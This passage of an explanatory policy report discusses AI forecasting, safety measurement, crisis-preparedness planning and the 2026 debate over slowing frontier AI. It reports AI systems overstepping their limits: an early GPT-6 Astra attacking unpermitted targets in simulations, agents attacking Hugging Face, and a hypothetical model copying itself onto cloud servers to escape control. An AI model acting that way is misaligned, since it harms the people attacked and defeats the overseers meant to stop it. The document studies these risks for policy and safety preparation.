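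But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If AI doubled novices' chance of success from 10% to 20%, a trial with about 76 people using AI and 76 without it would find no statistically significant difference more often than not. The systems tested are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial's result is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots turned beginners into capable virologists, but it doesn't measure how much current systems help beginners or how much any system helps trained biologists.

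### Whose forecasts have been right?

Forecasts that have come due can show how well experts predict AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts about the technology's future. In 2026, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The public tends to expect even slower progress, so it was probably further off.

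Superforecasters and the panel expect fairly similar futures. In spring 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform a top professional, one better than 90% of colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among answers that assumed this would happen before 2100, the median was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Underestimating benchmark scores counts against experts who expect slow progress, but less than it seems to. Scores on different tests usually rise together when a better model comes out, so underestimating five of them may be closer to one mistake than to five. Someone who is good at predicting test scores also doesn't necessarily know whether AI will escape human control, and it may take decades to find out whether forecasts about that were right.

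Some of the people most worried about AI have also made forecasts that were too low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that range, though its lowest plausible figure, 1.3, is at the top of it.

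The AI 2027 scenario erred in the other direction. Its writers graded its early predictions and found that real progress was slower than predicted. By late 2026, AI in the scenario completes software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He compares the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's internal work at 80% success, which is a harder standard than METR's tests, but nobody has shown an AI that reliably does months of ordinary software work.

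The scenario has done better on research speed. Mowshowitz argues that METR's estimate of a twofold speedup puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's writers also seem to have moved their dates earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The two results are hard to reconcile, because in the scenario research speeds up as AI takes over longer and longer tasks. Many short tasks, chosen and checked by people, may speed up research more than the writers expected, or the index may exaggerate Anthropic's gains.

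### Can anyone measure control and response?

Tests leave little doubt that AI is improving quickly at tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. They provide much less evidence about whether people can control it, and higher scores can be a cause for concern. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulations using an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on a target it had no permission to touch, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more willing to attack or simply better at it. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations, or show how often Astra would do this with its safeguards on.

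A developer also has to decide what a measurement means for its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR interpreted the threshold differently even though they had seen much of the same private data, so better data alone may not produce a timely decision.

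Measures of how institutions respond are rarer still. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth sped up after the attack on Hugging Face. This measures effort, and the extra hours may or may not make the company better at stopping a dangerous system. It would be more useful to record how long each developer takes to notice that an agent has exceeded its limits, stop it and warn the people affected. The incidents of 2026 provide a few such times, mostly days or weeks, but too few to show a trend.

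## What can institutions prepare while experts disagree?

Governments and companies have to decide how to prepare for advanced AI while experts still disagree about it. Some measures are worth taking whichever experts are right, because they are cheap and would help in many kinds of crisis. Others, such as slowing AI development, make sense mainly to people who think serious danger is fairly likely.

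### Act early or wait?

The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the science and to how much more AI companies know about their systems than outsiders do. A government that acts early may write the wrong rules. For example, some existing rules apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. But a government that waits risks acting too late, because the best models improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years.

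In an invented example, a government faces one of two futures. In the slow one, AI spreads gradually and does moderate harm. In the fast one, it causes a severe crisis. The government can wait, set up an emergency response team, or restrict the use of AI agents. The table gives the total cost of each choice in billions of dollars, including lost benefits and any harm that still happens.

| Policy | Slow future | Fast future |
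|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 200 |
| Set up a response team | 9 | 120 |
| Restrict AI agents | 44 | 60 |

The team itself costs $2 billion. It prevents $3 billion of harm in the slow future and $82 billion in the fast one, so it beats waiting in both. Two officials who can't agree on the chance of the fast future can still agree to set it up. They would probably disagree about the restrictions. If *p* is the chance of the fast future, the team and the restrictions cost the same on average when

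9 + 111*p* = 44 + 16*p*,

which gives a *p* of about 37%. Only an official who thinks the fast future is more likely than that should prefer the restrictions.

Few real measures are worth their cost in every future. If the response team cost $4 billion, it would raise the total cost in the slow future from $10 billion to $11 billion, but it would still be worth having for anyone who put the chance of the fast future above about 1.3%. Many sceptics would accept a measure like this, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

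### Planning for capabilities instead of ranking risks

Governments usually rank risks by how likely they are and how much damage they would do, then prepare for those that rank highest. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI. Its main example is the United Kingdom, whose National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

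The likelihood cut-off alone probably wouldn't exclude AI. Even the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. That averages about 1 in 64,000 a year, and lesser disasters are more likely. The two-year horizon is the bigger obstacle. A crisis that officials expected in 2035 wouldn't enter the assessment until 2033, which may be too late to hire and train people to deal with it.

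Ranking risks can also fail to prepare a country for one that everyone takes seriously. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't allow for a virus spreading from people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues start instead from what a government would have to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but officials can find out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. The method comes from defence and homeland security, and the version for AI has four steps:

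1. Planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The researchers use four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They vary each kind in three yes-or-no ways, such as whether somebody intended the harm.
2. They list the capabilities a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The full list has 65.
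3. They judge each capability in each scenario. They ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others.
4. They decide what to build first by applying a stated rule. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects, while a stricter rule counts only those that could change the outcome of the crisis.

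The government then has to check which of these capabilities it already has and fill the gaps. Mengesha and colleagues leave that audit for later work.

They tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that 12 would generally need to be prepared in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules, so a government could start there before deciding how much risk to accept. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to end them. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

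Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each capability independently had a 90% chance of being ready, a government would have about a 28% chance of having all 12 ready (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). Biological and cyber crises left more room for improvisation, because governments already have institutions that deal with them.

The researchers present these results only as illustrations. At most two people rated each capability, and a full assessment with several raters would take thousands of judgements. When no government has taken an action, raters can only guess whether it would work.

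The method also depends on forecasts more than it appears to. Every scenario counts equally, so the result depends largely on which scenarios planners choose. When the US government planned this way in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, and its list of capabilities was weighted toward terrorism too. Most of the AI scenarios fit a future of very fast progress, so someone who expects slow change could fairly object that the choice of scenarios reflects the other side's fears. The ratings also don't show how much to spend or when.

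The UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, led by the Cabinet Office, tested all 23 of the country's general capabilities for responding to emergencies and included red teaming for the first time. It had no set of AI scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues found no department responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require. Good results would therefore be weak evidence that officials could stop a runaway AI agent. An exercise based on the cloud example would be more useful. One team could play the developer and another the cloud company, while observers time how long officials take to learn of the problem, find someone with authority and shut the machines down.

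### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. Its main attraction is that nobody has to predict which AI system will cause trouble. To prepare for cyberattacks, for example, a hospital can require a second login step, divide its network so that an intruder can't reach all of it, keep offline backups and report attacks so that other hospitals can learn from them.

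Most of these precautions also work against ordinary criminals, so they would be worth paying for even if AI progress stopped. But Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well resilience measures work against harm from AI. Investors have too little reason to fund these precautions, because whoever pays gets only a small part of the benefit. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total at most £4 million, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that money is also for other causes.

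Resilience in one sector can also depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. The most serious objection is Yampolskiy's point that people can't recover from every disaster. Offline backups would be useless after a permanent loss of control over AI.

### Safeguards tied to thresholds

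Governments could also adopt "if-then commitments" like those in the developers' safety frameworks. In the invented example, the government would restrict AI agents only if tests showed that the fast future was arriving. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever reach the threshold can agree to such a rule without giving up much.

American developers support the approach, and the mainly Chinese World Internet Conference group also recommends it for the gravest harms.

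It only works if someone recognises in time that a model has reached the threshold. Developers' thresholds differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Anthropic and METR disagreed about one of Anthropic's thresholds after seeing much of the same evidence. Governments also need people who can act once a developer reports a problem. California's reporting law has applied since January 2026 and New York's will apply from January 2027, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that such laws assume the government can trace the cause of a failure, contain it and repair the damage.

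### Slowing the frontier

The most disputed strategy is to deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some were chief executives or chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that day, lists 267 of them as anonymous.

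In an open letter, employees of frontier AI companies say there is a real risk that AI capabilities will soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. As Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they want to be able to slow down later and are not asking for a slowdown now. The letter later passed 1,200 signatures, so the worry is widespread in these companies, but we can't tell from the count what share of their staff have it.

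Companies hesitate to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. If the comparison is right, companies would need penalties for cheating as well as ways to check on one another. Reliable checks might be enough if each company would willingly slow down as long as the others did. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company is open to slowing down but that he worries competitors won't want to coordinate.

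In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

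Amodei wants every leading company to let independent evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help because some agreements between competitors could be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so he wants its cooperation while trying to keep it behind in AI.

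Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, from Common Dreams, reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day wait, as Michael Parekh reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

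A waiting period would cause little delay if progress stayed slow, because companies already take months to produce a new generation of models. It would matter much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly slow rapid self-improvement.

### Objections to slowing down

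*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. So the two countries whose agreement matters most each have reason to suspect that a slowdown would help the other.

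The US administration doesn't oppose every delay. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thinks research is unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse but not from accidents in testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

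Other critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect Anthropic's place among the leaders.

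The employees' request is easier to justify than an immediate slowdown, because developing ways to verify a slowdown would cost far less than slowing down. A government that waits to develop these tools until it wants to use them may be too late. A sceptic can still object that governments will be tempted to use such tools once they exist.

### Measures with support from several sides

Incident reporting has unusually wide support. Amodei wants the evaluators inside companies to report incidents, and the World Internet Conference report recommends sharing such reports across companies and countries. The White House agreed in September to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Companies may fear that reports will embarrass them or reveal weaknesses to attackers. A rule could partly address these fears by keeping reports confidential until the company has fixed the problem.

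People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who see AI as a normal technology both support independent testing. Supporters of AI 2027 and of AI as Normal Technology called for independent audits in a joint statement. American security practitioners rated testing the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes compulsory testing before release. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a strongly partisan article, he called one proposal a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects long delays that would let China win, and rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Delay is a real problem, but a law could limit it by letting a developer release a model after a fixed period unless the testers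 have found a specific danger. Hurried testers would miss more, however.

The same joint statement called for more technical expertise in government. People who want officials to adopt AI faster also have a reason to agree, because expert staff can approve good products sooner. The main obstacle is pay, since AI companies can usually offer much more than a ministry. Officials who hope to join one of those companies later may also be reluctant to offend it.

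The World Internet Conference group supports joint exercises, and found that few countries have stable arrangements for them. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, governments and companies built their response networks only after the crisis had begun. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis now, and checking which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators it could call on.

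Support for exercises between countries is narrower, because the American practitioners rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. Governments may also hesitate to reveal their weaknesses to other countries. They could start with allies and use scenarios based on published threats, which contain no secret intelligence.
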